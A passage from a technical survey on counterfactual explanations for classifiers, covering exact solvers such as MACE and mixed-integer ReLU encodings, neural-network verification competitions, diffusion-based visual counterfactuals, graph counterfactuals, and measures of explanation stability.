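The refutation at 0.75 is a proof by cases. Whether the unit is on or off, the score stays below zero between −0.75 and 0.75, so the network approves no input in that range. The proof has only two cases because the network has one unit, and a network with 20 units can have about a million.

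MACE does not need gradients, so it also works for classifiers that have none. For a decision tree, it turns each path from the root to a leaf into a list of conditions. Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and a neural network with two layers of 10 units, using the Adult and COMPAS data and a set of credit-card records called Credit. In each setting, they took 500 people who had received the unfavourable prediction, and MACE returned a counterfactual for every one.

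The simplest method compared with MACE looks up the most similar person in the data who received the other prediction. For the neural network on Adult under L1, MACE's answers were on average 93 per cent closer to the original person than the one looked up. On COMPAS they were only 3 per cent closer, probably because COMPAS has just five features, four of which take only a few values, so the data already contain someone very similar. Looking up a person can therefore give an answer close to the minimum, but confirming that it is close requires the solver.

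The tolerance has to be small compared with the distances being measured. MACE divides each feature's change by that feature's range, so that every distance falls between 0 and 1. For the decision tree on Credit under L1, MACE's answers were on average 66 per cent closer than the most similar person at a tolerance of 0.001, and 96 per cent closer at 0.00001. Many of the true minima must have been far below 0.001, so an answer within 0.001 of the minimum could still be many times farther away than the nearest one. Under L0 this problem is easily avoided, because the distance can take only a few values. With Credit's 14 features, any tolerance below 1/14 gives the exact answer.

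A loose tolerance can also leave unnecessary changes in the advice. With a tolerance of 0.001, MACE's advice to one borrower was to reduce his latest bill from $370 to $368 and raise his latest payment from $40 to $1,448. The $2 reduction is probably due to the tolerance, since an exactly nearest counterfactual under L1 contains no unnecessary change.

Each extra decimal place of tolerance needs only three or four more queries, but a single query can be very slow. Trees, forests and logistic regression took less than two minutes per person on average in every setting. For a neural network with only 20 hidden units, Karimi and colleagues summarise the times as one minute to three hours, but they report in their table an average of more than 12 hours per person for the Adult dataset under the L1 distance at the finer tolerance.

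### Encoding a ReLU unit for an optimiser

Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, replaced the logic solver with mixed-integer programming. A mixed-integer program minimises a quantity subject to constraints, usually linear, and requires some variables to be whole numbers. Companies have used such programs for decades to plan routes and schedules, so the software is highly developed. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that the best solvers for linear problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware.

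A ReLU unit is not linear, but one extra variable makes it fit. Let z be the unit's weighted sum and h = max(0, z) its output. Suppose z is known to lie between a lower bound l, which is negative, and an upper bound u, which is positive. The encoding adds a variable b that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·b
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − b)

If b = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z, so the unit is on. If b = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, which together with h ≥ 0 gives h = 0, so the unit is off. The encoding is exact, and a whole network is a list of such units joined by linear equations. *CONFEX* (2025), which presents an uncertainty-aware counterfactual method, notes that a final sigmoid or softmax layer can be left out because the scores that enter it already determine the class.

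The solver uses branch and bound to avoid trying every combination of zeros and ones. It first solves a relaxed problem in which b may be any number between 0 and 1. The relaxed problem allows everything the real network does and more, so its smallest distance is a valid L. If L is too low, the solver picks a unit, splits the problem into b = 0 and b = 1, and relaxes each part again. It discards any part whose lower bound is above the best U found so far. A solver stopped early still reports an L and a U, but with a wider gap between them.

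Tight values of l and u limit how much the relaxed problem can differ from the real one. In the one-input network, z = −x − 0.5, so if x can lie between −3 and 3, then l = −3.5 and u = 2.5. At x = 0 with b = 0.5, the constraints allow h to be as large as 1.25, although the real unit outputs 0 there. The relaxed score is then −3 + 8 × 1.25 = 7, so the original input counts as approved in the relaxed problem and L is 0. If x lies between −0.75 and 0.75, then l = −1.25 and u = 0.25, and the highest relaxed score is −1.75, which refutes the query at 0.75 without any splitting.

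For distances up to 0.5, z cannot be positive, so the unit is always off and needs no b. Each time the bounds fix a unit's state, the number of remaining combinations halves.

Mohammadi and colleagues describe two ways to compute the bounds. Interval arithmetic works through the network layer by layer, taking the worst case for each unit separately. It is fast, but the errors build up. In their example, two inputs each lie between −1 and 2. One unit computes their sum, another computes minus their sum, and the output adds the two, so it is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −6 to 6 because it bounds each unit without accounting for the other. The slower method keeps the connections between units and solves two small linear programs per unit, one for its lowest value and one for its highest. In the example, this gives exactly 0.

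The need for tight bounds also changes the order of the search. MACE starts in the middle of the range, where the bounds are loose. MIP-EXP, one of Mohammadi and colleagues' methods, starts with a tiny distance and doubles it until a counterfactual appears, then uses binary search on the last interval, so most of its queries cover small regions with tight bounds. Another of their methods, MIP-OBJ, minimises the distance directly in a single program that covers the whole range.

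### Mohammadi and colleagues' experiments

The main tests used the Adult, COMPAS and Credit datasets, with 500 people in each setting, and again a network with two layers of 10 units. MIP-EXP and MIP-OBJ found counterfactuals at about the same distances as MACE, as they should if all three are exact, and were much faster. They also worked under L2 on Adult and Credit, where MACE did not. The comparison of times includes only people for whom every method finished, which excludes those on whom MACE ran out of time, so it probably understates the improvement.

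To compare MIP-OBJ with DiCE, Mohammadi and colleagues used L1, the only distance that DiCE supports, and switched off DiCE's reward for diversity. MIP-OBJ was faster and returned closer counterfactuals. DiCE's main weakness here was distance, since it found a valid counterfactual for everyone in the three datasets except 2 of the 500 people on Adult.

The next tests used wider and deeper networks, with 50 people for each network size. MACE soon became too slow. The mixed-integer methods scaled much better, though on the larger Credit and Adult networks their running time grew faster than DiCE's. They still found much closer counterfactuals than DiCE did.

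Depth also caused numerical problems. In theory, an exact method finds a counterfactual for everyone who has one, but on COMPAS, averaged over networks of increasing depth, MIP-OBJ succeeded for 99.1 per cent of people and MIP-EXP for 93.7 per cent. DiCE succeeded for 96.4 per cent. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the MIP failures to numerical instability in the solver when a program has many variables in deeply nested relations. They say the instability sometimes increased the distances too, and they left the analysis to future work.

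The encoding shows one way this can happen. A solver that works with rounded numbers may accept b = 0.00001 as zero. If u is 10,000, the constraint h ≤ u·b then allows a unit that should be off to output 0.1. Tighter bounds also reduce this error. Mohammadi and colleagues sensibly suggest running both methods and comparing the results, but needing this check means that neither proof is fully reliable by itself.

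*DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested MIP-OBJ and MIP-EXP on larger networks, 64 units wide and 2, 4 or 8 layers deep, using four tabular datasets and a limit of 60 seconds per person. At least one of the two methods certified the minimum in 3,448 of 5,400 cases, or 64 per cent. The rate was 75 per cent under L∞, 60 per cent under L1 and 57 per cent under L2.

### How large a network current verifiers can handle

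A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has some property, for instance that it gives every input within a certain distance the same label. If the property fails, the verifier looks for an input that breaks it. Each step of the binary search is one such check, so better verifiers also make it easier to find nearest examples.

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition with a time limit for each query. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 8 teams and 25 sets of queries in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report 13 tools and 30 sets in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast computation of bounds on graphics processors with branch and bound. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two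 months with an AI coding agent, came a close second.

The table gives the winner's results on three sets from 2026. A query counts as solved if the tool proved the property or found an input that violates it.

| Networks | Inputs | Parameters | Average time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 5 | 13,000 | 2 minutes | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 17 minutes | 20 of 21 |
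| Photograph classifiers with 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |

The collision networks have 300 units each. When researchers first verified them in 2017, queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 within the limit. The second row shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. With only five inputs, a verifier can divide the input region into small pieces and get tight bounds on each, even for a very large network. This is encouraging for loan decisions, which usually have far fewer inputs than a photograph.

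The result for photographs is harder to interpret. That set excludes queries that a basic method could already prove, so the success rate over all queries would be higher than 80 per cent. But the networks were trained with the same method, which makes them easier to verify than ordinary networks.

Even the best tools fail on some queries about networks trained to be verifiable. For six such image classifiers, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 queries within 1,000 seconds each, and on one of the six it failed on 14 per cent. The competition included 60 queries about these networks, many chosen for their difficulty, and the winner solved 38, with an average limit of six minutes. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 queries allow only one pixel to change.

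Certifying the nearest distance takes more than one query, and the last queries tend to be the hardest. On the one-input network, the highest relaxed score is −1.75 for the query at 0.75 and −0.44 for the query at 0.9375. As the queried distance approaches the true minimum, this score approaches zero, so a solver needs tighter bounds or more splitting. A tool that easily proves that a photograph has no adversarial example within a small distance may still be unable to find the distance to the nearest one.

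### The guarantee comes from the solver

MACE and the two mixed-integer methods guarantee nearness, but not all counterfactual methods do. Pal and colleagues point out that DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues guarantee neither that the result is valid nor that its distance is minimal.

An adversarial example can be proved to be the nearest. Carlini and colleagues did this in 2017, three years before MACE, using the same binary search with an exact solver called Reluplex. Reluplex handled only L∞, so they added L1 by writing the absolute value as |v| = max(0, 2v) − v. This adds one ReLU unit for each of the 784 pixels in a digit image, and the L1 runs typically took longer.

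Unlike an attack, a proof can show whether a defence removes close adversarial examples or only makes them harder to find. On 35 cases that the solver finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average smallest distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because these distances are proven minimums, no attack, including any invented later, can find a closer example in those cases.

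The table sorts methods by what they were built for and by whether they can prove a lower bound on a bent boundary.

| Method | Built for | Proves a lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, projected gradient descent | attacks | no |
| Wachter and colleagues, DiCE | explanations | no |
| Reluplex with binary search | attacks | yes |
| Wang and colleagues, for 1-nearest-neighbour classifiers | attacks | yes |
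| MACE, MIP-EXP, MIP-OBJ | explanations | yes |

On a straight boundary, DeepFool's formula is itself a proof, which again has nothing to do with its being an attack.

A tool described as "verification" does not necessarily prove its results either. SobolBox, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, samples a network's outputs and improves the most extreme ones by local search. If it finds no violation, it reports that the property holds, but its developer says this is not a proof. SuperSimple, which another entrant wrote as a baseline, first runs projected gradient descent to look for a violation and then computes bounds to prove that there is none, so it uses an adversarial search for U and a proof for L.

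Mohammadi and colleagues object that methods for adversarial examples cannot be applied directly to counterfactuals, and they are right about the constraints. A loan application has categories and fixed features, and in Pal and colleagues' tests on tabular data, DeepFool and FAB mostly returned inputs that had the desired class but broke a constraint. A solver can handle such constraints with a few more lines in its program. An occupation with k categories becomes k variables, each 0 or 1, that add up to 1, and a rule that age cannot fall becomes a single inequality. Mohammadi and colleagues also make diversity a constraint by requiring each new suggestion to lie at least a fixed distance from the earlier ones. Each suggestion is then the nearest that meets this requirement, though each further one takes longer to compute.

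A search without a proof can still be very accurate. Pal and colleagues' method, DASH, combines changes to single features with steps along the gradient. On the 3,448 cases with a certified minimum, it always returned a valid counterfactual, and it came within 5 per cent of the minimum in 99 per cent of cases under L1, 96 per cent under L2 and 92 per cent under L∞. These are the cases that an exact solver could finish within a minute, so they may be easier than the rest. Pal and colleagues suggest combining DASH with certified lower bounds, which would be sensible because a good U lets a solver discard more of the problem early.

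### Limits of the guarantee

With a proof, the bank can tell an applicant that no smaller change would have been enough to change the decision. This holds only for the model, distance and constraints used in the proof. If the bank retrains the model, the decision boundary moves and the proof no longer applies.

If a constraint is added, the lower bound L still holds, because a new constraint can remove valid inputs but cannot add any. The input at distance U, however, may no longer be allowed. Similarly, a lower bound under L∞ also holds under L2 and L1 if all three use the same units, because the L∞ distance of any change is at most its L2 distance, which is at most its L1 distance. The bound may be weak, though. For the applicant at (1, 0.5), the L∞ minimum of 0.714 implies that the L1 minimum is at least 0.714, but the L1 minimum is actually 1.25.

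The proof guarantees that no input is nearer, but several inputs may be equally near. Suppose the bank gave income and savings equal weight, with the score 4a + 4b − 10. The applicant would be 4 points short, and under L1 every way of dividing an extra £10,000 between income and savings would be a nearest change. A solver returns one of these changes, but the proof does not show that it is better advice than the others.

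The proof also usually assumes exact arithmetic, but a real network rounds. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input has had to meet its constraints exactly. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result does not count against a tool that proved the property holds. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise and that inputs extremely close to the boundary can still change class depending on the software that runs the network.

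Solvers can also contain bugs. The 2026 results list 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. Users can easily detect a wrong U by running the classifier, but they mostly have to trust the solver for L. In the long term, the organisers want to require a written proof with every claim that a property holds, so that a separate program can check the claim.

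Finally, the nearest input may be implausible. For a random forest trained on Adult, Karimi and colleagues found that the nearest counterfactual changed the person's age in 20 per cent of cases under L1 and 84 per cent under L∞. It made the person younger in 7 per cent of cases under L1 and 34 per cent under L∞. When they prohibited any change of age, the distance for the people affected doubled on average under L1 and rose by a third under L∞. Their other constraints keep each feature within the range and type found in the data, but check features one at a time, so they would allow an 18-year-old with a doctorate.

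## What a minimal change tells a person about a decision

A proof of nearness shows that no closer input would have changed the decision, but a person may still learn little from the nearest input that does. With the bank's linear score, they learn a good deal. The smallest L2 change for the refused applicant adds 0.6 to income and 0.8 to savings, the same proportion as the score's weights, 3 and 4, so the applicant could work out from the change alone that savings count for a third more than income. But the smallest change to a photograph usually looks like faint static, and a person can't tell from it what the classifier relied on.

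### Reading importance from the smallest change

Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *FIMAP*, argue that the smallest change that alters a decision also measures how much each feature mattered to it. The change points toward the nearest part of the decision boundary, so the features that change most are those the decision most depends on. They add that people often ask for an explanation because they suspect a decision was wrong, and the smallest change shows them what would have altered it.

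FIMAP trains two neural networks instead of running a new search for every input. The first learns to imitate the classifier, so the method works even for classifiers without gradients, such as random forests. The second takes an input and outputs a change to it. Its training rewards changes that switch the label the first network assigns, and penalises the squared length of the change.

Chapman-Rounds and colleagues compared FIMAP with LIME, a widely used method that fits a linear model to a classifier's outputs around one input and reports the weights. They used a random forest and 2,000 points from an artificial dataset shaped like two interlocking crescents. After they reversed the sign of FIMAP's changes, the two sets of explanations had an average cosine similarity of 0.936, where 1 means the same direction. LIME took 214 seconds. FIMAP took 53.5 seconds to train and then explained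 all 2,000 points in about a hundredth of a second. The length of each FIMAP change was also useful, because a very short one means the decision could easily have gone the other way.

This agreement depends on which distance is used. In the bank example, the L2 change recovers the weights. The L1 change raises only savings, which would suggest that income played no part, and the L∞ change raises both equally, which would suggest that they matter equally. Sparse changes suit loan advice, but they are therefore a poor guide to how much each feature matters.

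Another problem is that FIMAP gives no proximity guarantee, so its changes may include some that were not needed to change the decision. In the Adult income data, a random forest had placed a 36-year-old Black man in the lower income group. FIMAP changed his race to white, his age to 40.5 and his weekly hours from 40 to 42.7, and the forest then placed him in the higher group. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues conclude that changing his race was sufficient, but his age and hours had changed too. They could have tested this by restoring his original age and hours and running the forest again.

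### Explanations and counterexamples

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proves an exact connection between the two for classifiers whose features take a limited number of values. The paper defines an explanation of a decision as a set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and from which no value can be dropped without losing that guarantee. A counterexample is defined the same way, except that the set guarantees a different decision.

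Suppose a bank asks three yes-or-no questions and approves anyone who has a steady income and also has either savings or a guarantor.

| Explanations of an approval | Counterexamples |
|---|---|
| income yes, savings yes | income no |
| income yes, guarantor yes | savings no, guarantor no |

Every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature. If one pair did not, an applicant could match both, and the bank would have to approve and refuse the same person. Each column can therefore be worked out from the other. The counterexamples are the sets of answers that contradict at least one value in each explanation and would no longer do so if any answer were removed. Answering "no" to income contradicts both explanations. A set without that answer has to contradict savings in one explanation and the guarantor in the other.

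The counterexamples also show the smallest change that would turn an approval into a refusal. An applicant who answered "yes" to everything needs one change to match "income no" and two to match the other counterexample, so the nearest refused applicant differs only in the answer on income. Ignatiev and colleagues call this an adversarial example, without requiring the refusal to be a mistake. From it, the applicant can learn that income is part of every explanation of the approval, because every explanation has to contradict "income no". To learn about savings or guarantors, the applicant needs the other counterexample.

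A single change can also leave out a condition. If an approved applicant has an income and savings but no guarantor, losing the savings leads to a refusal. "Savings no" is still not a counterexample, because it leads to a refusal only for people without a guarantor. The bank could truthfully tell this applicant, "Without your savings, we would have refused you", but that wouldn't explain that the refusal also depends on having no guarantor.

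Ignatiev and colleagues tested the connection on ReLU networks that tell a handwritten 5 from a 6. They reduced the images to black and white and let only the pixels in a small patch vary. For one image of a 5, the patch had 20 pixels, and each was an explanation by itself because keeping it black was enough to keep the label. A counterexample must contradict every explanation, so the only counterexample made all 20 pixels white. The researchers had chosen a patch they expected to be crucial. The method is hard to apply to whole images because it repeatedly solves NP-hard problems and the number of explanations can grow exponentially.

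### Why the smallest change to an image looks like noise

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) raises a common objection to using adversarial changes as explanations: they exploit weaknesses of the classifier instead of altering anything a person would recognise. It adds that they fail to highlight the features that would need to change for a different decision. This second claim goes too far, because if faint noise switches the label, the classifier's decision does depend on that pattern of pixels. The explanation is therefore true of the classifier, even though people can't interpret it.

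Elliott, Law and Russell (2021), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, discuss two reasons why the changes look like noise. One is that tiny changes add up over many pixels, as they do for linear classifiers. The other is that a deep network can amplify a change at every layer, a problem known as exploding gradients. If each of 20 layers stretched a well-chosen change by 30 per cent, the change would end up about 190 times as large. So the smallest change is one that the network amplifies strongly, whether or not it is related to the object in the picture.

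### Penalising changes in the inner layers

Elliott and colleagues tried to block this amplification. Their search minimises

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ · (squared change in the inner layers) + λ · ‖x′ − x‖²

Here M is the original class's lead over its closest rival, and T is a negative target, which pushes the search past the boundary. The middle term compares the outputs of chosen inner layers for the original and altered images, so it penalizes a change that starts small but grows inside the network. In the main tests, λ′ was 10,000 and λ was 1.

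The altered images still looked the same as the originals, so Elliott and colleagues turned the changes into maps that highlight the most altered pixels. They tested the maps in four ways:

- Localisation draws a box around the largest highlighted region and counts an error if it overlaps too little with the object's true box.
- Deletion turns pixels grey, starting with the most highlighted, and measures how slowly the classifier's response falls.
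- Insertion restores pixels to a blurred image in the same order and measures how quickly the response recovers.
- Pointing checks whether the most highlighted pixel lies on the object.

| Test | Without the inner penalty | With it | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation error (lower is better) | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
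| Pointing (higher is better) | 81.2% | 85.1% | 88.0% |

The penalty helped in every test. Multiplying the map by the classifier's gradient lowered the localisation error further, to 0.41. The method's lead over others in localisation is less certain, because Elliott and colleagues used half of the test images to choose which layers to penalise.

A map can also score well on localisation and pointing tests by highlighting the object, even if the classifier relied on the background. Deletion and insertion tests are better evidence because they measure the classifier's response. But even an accurate map shows only where the image changed. It can show that the classifier responded to a butterfly and not to the flowers around it, but not how the butterfly would have to look to get another label.

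### Filtering the attack through a diffusion model

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, wanted changes that people could see, without altering the classifier. Their method, ACE, uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. ACE works in two steps:

1. It runs projected gradient descent, but adds a little noise to the image and has the diffusion model clean it before the classifier sees it. The cleaning also removes most adversarial noise, so the attack has to find a change that survives, such as a different mouth.
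2. It marks the regions that changed most and restores the original image everywhere else. This is necessary because the cleaning can alter a person's hair when only the smile matters.

On faces and driving scenes, the classifier gave the desired label to at least 95 per cent of ACE's altered images. ACE's faces were also closer to the originals than those from an earlier diffusion method, as measured by a face-recognition network, with a similarity of 0.87 against 0.73 when the target was a smile. ACE did less well on pairs of animals from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where its success rate ranged from 47 per cent for zebras and sorrel horses with an L1 penalty to 97 per cent for two breeds of cat with an L2 penalty. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that the classifier also uses an animal's surroundings, so changing its coat may not be enough to change the label. Each explanation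 takes about 500 passes through the diffusion model.

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier's output can vary erratically even among realistic images, and that the smallest realistic change may depend on one of these local variations. ACE has no safeguard against this. Bender and colleagues train a smoother copy of the classifier and follow the copy's gradient, but stop only when the original classifier changes its decision. The final image therefore changes the original classifier's decision, even though the smoothing steers the search away from that classifier's local quirks.

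### Changing the classifier

Another option is to train a classifier whose nearest counterfactuals are easier to recognise. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, provide some evidence that the classifier matters more than the attack. Their attack, ATOS, tries to confine its changes to a few compact patches. It slides a small window across the image and adds a penalty for each position:

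1 − exp(−(sum of squared changes in the window) / 2σ²)

The search gradually lowers σ. If a window contains one change of 0.1, its penalty is about 0.005 at σ = 1 but almost 1 at σ = 0.01, so the total approaches the number of windows that contain any change. Because the windows overlap, neighbouring changes add less to the total than scattered ones. In a row of pixels with windows two pixels wide, changing two neighbours affects three windows, while changing two distant pixels affects four.

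ATOS changed the label of every test image. When it had to produce the least likely label on an ordinary network for large photographs, it changed 2,261 windows, while the closest rival changed 5,830. Heshmati and colleagues acknowledge that the result was still not meaningful to the human eye. On two networks built to resist attacks, the same method produced visible changes that resembled the new class. When any wrong label was acceptable, the new label was "snail" on both networks, but the two results looked different, which suggests that each reflected its own network. The evidence that people can recognise the new class is thin because it consists of pictures made from two sample photographs, with no test on human viewers.

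Altmeyer and colleagues train the classifier directly for plausible counterfactuals. Their method repeatedly searches for counterfactuals and compares each with a real member of the target class. It raises the classifier's score for the real example and lowers it for the counterfactual, so implausible changes gradually stop producing the target label. As the counterfactuals come to resemble real examples, the two effects cancel out. A further loss term trains the classifier to keep its label when the input changes only slightly.

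This method was compared with ordinary training on nine datasets, including the five real ones in the table below. Implausibility is the average L1 distance from a counterfactual to real members of the target class. The distance column gives the change in a counterfactual's distance from the original when some features, such as age, are held fixed. The last column gives the share of searches that succeeded when every feature could change.

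| Dataset | Implausibility | Distance | Valid under ordinary and new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | no clear change | no clear change | 99%, 68% |
| California housing | −11% | −44% | 100%, 100% |
| Credit-card default | −10% | +18% | 100%, 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | 100%, 94% |
| Handwritten digits | −6% | +35% | 100%, 100% |

Counterfactuals became modestly more plausible on four of the five datasets. The classifiers also withstood attacks much better, mostly with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Altmeyer and colleagues expected the distance to a counterfactual to fall because the training should make a classifier rely less on protected features, so that changes to the others have more effect. That does not seem to explain the largest fall, on Give Me Some Credit, where they measured more sensitivity to age after the new training than after ordinary training. The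 distance rose for the digits, probably because the ordinary network had accepted small adversarial changes that no longer worked. The researchers say that longer searches can raise the share of valid results.

They also warn that a bank could misuse this control over features. By choosing which features to protect, it could make its decisions depend more on things that are harder for some groups to change, such as education.

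### Adding connections to a graph

Attacks can also reveal explanations that counterfactual methods overlook. In a graph whose nodes might be people and whose edges are the connections between them, a graph neural network classifies each person partly from their neighbours. Counterfactual methods for such networks have mostly deleted edges, while attacks more often add them. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches.

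ATEX-CF gives the example of a lender that approves applicants with an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 and three connections, so the lender refuses her. Deleting connections cannot help, but adding one gets her the loan. ATEX-CF considers deleting edges near the person and adding edges that an existing attack proposes. It then looks for a small set of edits that changes the decision, penalizing unusual changes to the graph, and removes any unnecessary edits.

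Zhang and colleagues compared ten methods on six datasets using five measures, including success rate, number of edits, plausibility and speed. ATEX-CF had the best average rank, 2.40 against 4.67 for the runner-up, and came first or joint first in 20 of 30 comparisons, but it was one of the slower methods. Added edges clearly helped in a separate test on a network of scientific papers, where penalising them so heavily that they went unused lowered the success rate from 70 to 42 per cent.

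Part of the penalty for implausible edits divides each person's change in connections by one plus the number they already had, then adds the results. If Alice, who has three connections, connects to someone else with three, this part is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. If she connects to a billionaire with 999, it is 1/4 + 1/1000, or about 0.25. This part is therefore lower for the link to a billionaire, which Zhang and colleagues give as an example of an implausible edit. The other part, which measures changes in how closely a person's neighbours are connected to one another, might or might not correct this. A low penalty means only that the edit fits the shape of the graph, so Alice may still be unable to make the connection.

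### What plausibility costs

A plausible counterfactual can never be closer than the nearest one, because requiring plausibility only removes candidates. Suppose the most similar applicant the bank has approved is at (2.2, 1.6). Matching that applicant would take £12,000 more in income and £11,000 more in savings, an L2 distance of 1.63, compared with 1 for the nearest counterfactual.

The plausible change is also a worse guide to how the score works. It raises income more than savings, although the bank gives savings more weight, because it reflects how approved applicants differ from this one as well as the classifier's weights. An applicant may reasonably prefer it as advice, since the bank has lent to people with similar income and savings to those it proposes. An auditor who wants to understand the score learns more from the nearest change.

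With images, the larger risk is that a repair can hide a fault in the classifier. If a classifier responds to a faint pattern that a certain camera leaves in its pictures, a diffusion filter may remove the pattern, and the explanation will show a change to the face instead. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) also warns that counterfactual images can fail to match the classifier's decision logic. Bender and colleagues prefer an ugly image that correctly shows the features used over an attractive one that does not. Retraining causes a different problem, because the new classifier's explanations may be accurate but do not explain why the old one refused an applicant.

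Researchers can reduce these risks by treating an explanation as a hypothesis and testing it on the original classifier. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that many of ACE's changes from "young" to "old" added a frown. When they photographed one person with and without a frown, the frown changed the classifier's label from young to old. ACE's images also suggested that the classifier treated high cheekbones as a smile, and the classifier labeled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling. Red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence in that label. Each test used only one person, but the tests used real photographs and no filter.

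Limiting an explanation to sensible changes can hide a classifier's mistakes. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) steers an attack towards features causally relevant to the label and away from spurious ones. High cheekbones do not cause a smile, so if a classifier relies on them to detect one, a method of this kind could leave them unchanged and fail to reveal the mistake.

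## Stability when the input changes slightly

In *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2023) imagine a bank that refuses two applicants with almost the same finances but gives them very different advice. One is told to get a slightly higher salary, the other a higher degree and a better job. They also imagine a person who works towards one explanation, asks again, and receives a quite different one that makes the earlier effort useless.

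Such cases raise three separate questions:

- **Input stability:** do similar inputs receive similar explanations?
- **Margin for error:** does an altered input stay valid if the person carries out the change imprecisely?
- **Repeatability:** does the same search return the same answer when someone runs it again on the same input and model?

Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, surveyed 35 methods for making counterfactuals more robust. Five deal with changes to the input, nine with imprecise execution, and the rest with changes to the model or a choice between several models. None of the studies tested how people react to unstable explanations.

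### Measuring input stability

Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, define the local instability of an explanation as

E[ d(CF(x), CF(x̃)) ]

where x is the original input, x̃ is a random input near it, CF gives the altered input that the method returns, and E is the average over the possible choices of x̃. A lower value means a more stable explanation. The value depends on how the researcher picks the neighbours, for instance by adding random noise or by setting a few features to zero.

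Some methods return several answers, so Leofante and Potyka (2023) compare whole sets in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*. They measure the distance from each answer in one set to the closest answer in the other, in both directions. The average set distance is the average of the two directions' mean distances. The maximum set distance uses the largest distance in each direction instead of the mean. For the sets {−1, 3} and {−1}, the distances are 0 and 4 in one direction and 0 in the other, so the average set distance is 1 and the maximum set distance is 2. If each set has only one answer, both measures equal the ordinary distance between the two answers.

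### Where the answers jump

Neither exact methods nor gradient searches are stable everywhere. Both are unstable at some inputs of the one-input network that approves every value up to −1 and every value from 3 upwards.

| Input | Exact nearest point | Its distance | DeepFool's answer | Its distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −1 | 1.99 | 3 | 2.01 |
| 1.01 | 3 | 1.99 | 3 | 1.99 |
| −0.51 | −1 | 0.49 | −1 | 0.49 |
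| −0.49 | −1 | 0.51 | 3 | 3.49 |

The exact method's answer jumps at 1, which is equally far from both boundaries. DeepFool follows the slope, so its answer jumps at −0.5, where the slope reverses. Suppose the neighbours of 0.99 are spread evenly within 0.05 of it. Four in ten lie above 1, so the exact method has a local instability of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, while DeepFool's is zero. Around −0.51, DeepFool's local instability is 1.6 and the exact method's is zero.

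Proximity and stability are separate properties, so a stability score means little unless the distance is reported with it. Between −0.5 and 1, DeepFool is perfectly stable because it always returns the more distant boundary. Similarly, a bank could get a local instability of zero by recommending the same approved profile to every refused applicant, however far it was from the applicant's own.

With a linear score, the nearest point under L2 never jumps. It moves only by the part of the input's change that runs along the boundary. If the bank's refused applicant had £300 more income and £400 more savings, the nearest approved point would still be (1.6, 1.3). If the applicant had £400 more income and £300 less savings, it would move to (1.64, 1.27), exactly as far as the applicant moved.

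Artelt and colleagues prove that, for a linear score, adding independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of n features moves the counterfactual by an expected squared distance of n − 1. They call this a "curse of dimensionality", but the noise itself has an expected squared length of n, so on average the counterfactual moves slightly less than the input.

Their experiments show much the same thing. For three types of classifier, they added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every feature and measured the median L1 distance between the explanations before and after. The last column gives the average L1 length of the noise, which is about 0.8 per feature.

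| Data | Closest counterfactuals | Plausible counterfactuals | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, 13 features | 9.3 to 10.2 | 1.7 to 2.4 | 10.4 |
| Breast cancer, 30 features | 23.3 to 24.1 | 21.4 to 23.1 | 23.9 |
| Handwritten digits, 64 features | 53.7 to 57.7 | 48.8 to 49.5 | 51.1 |

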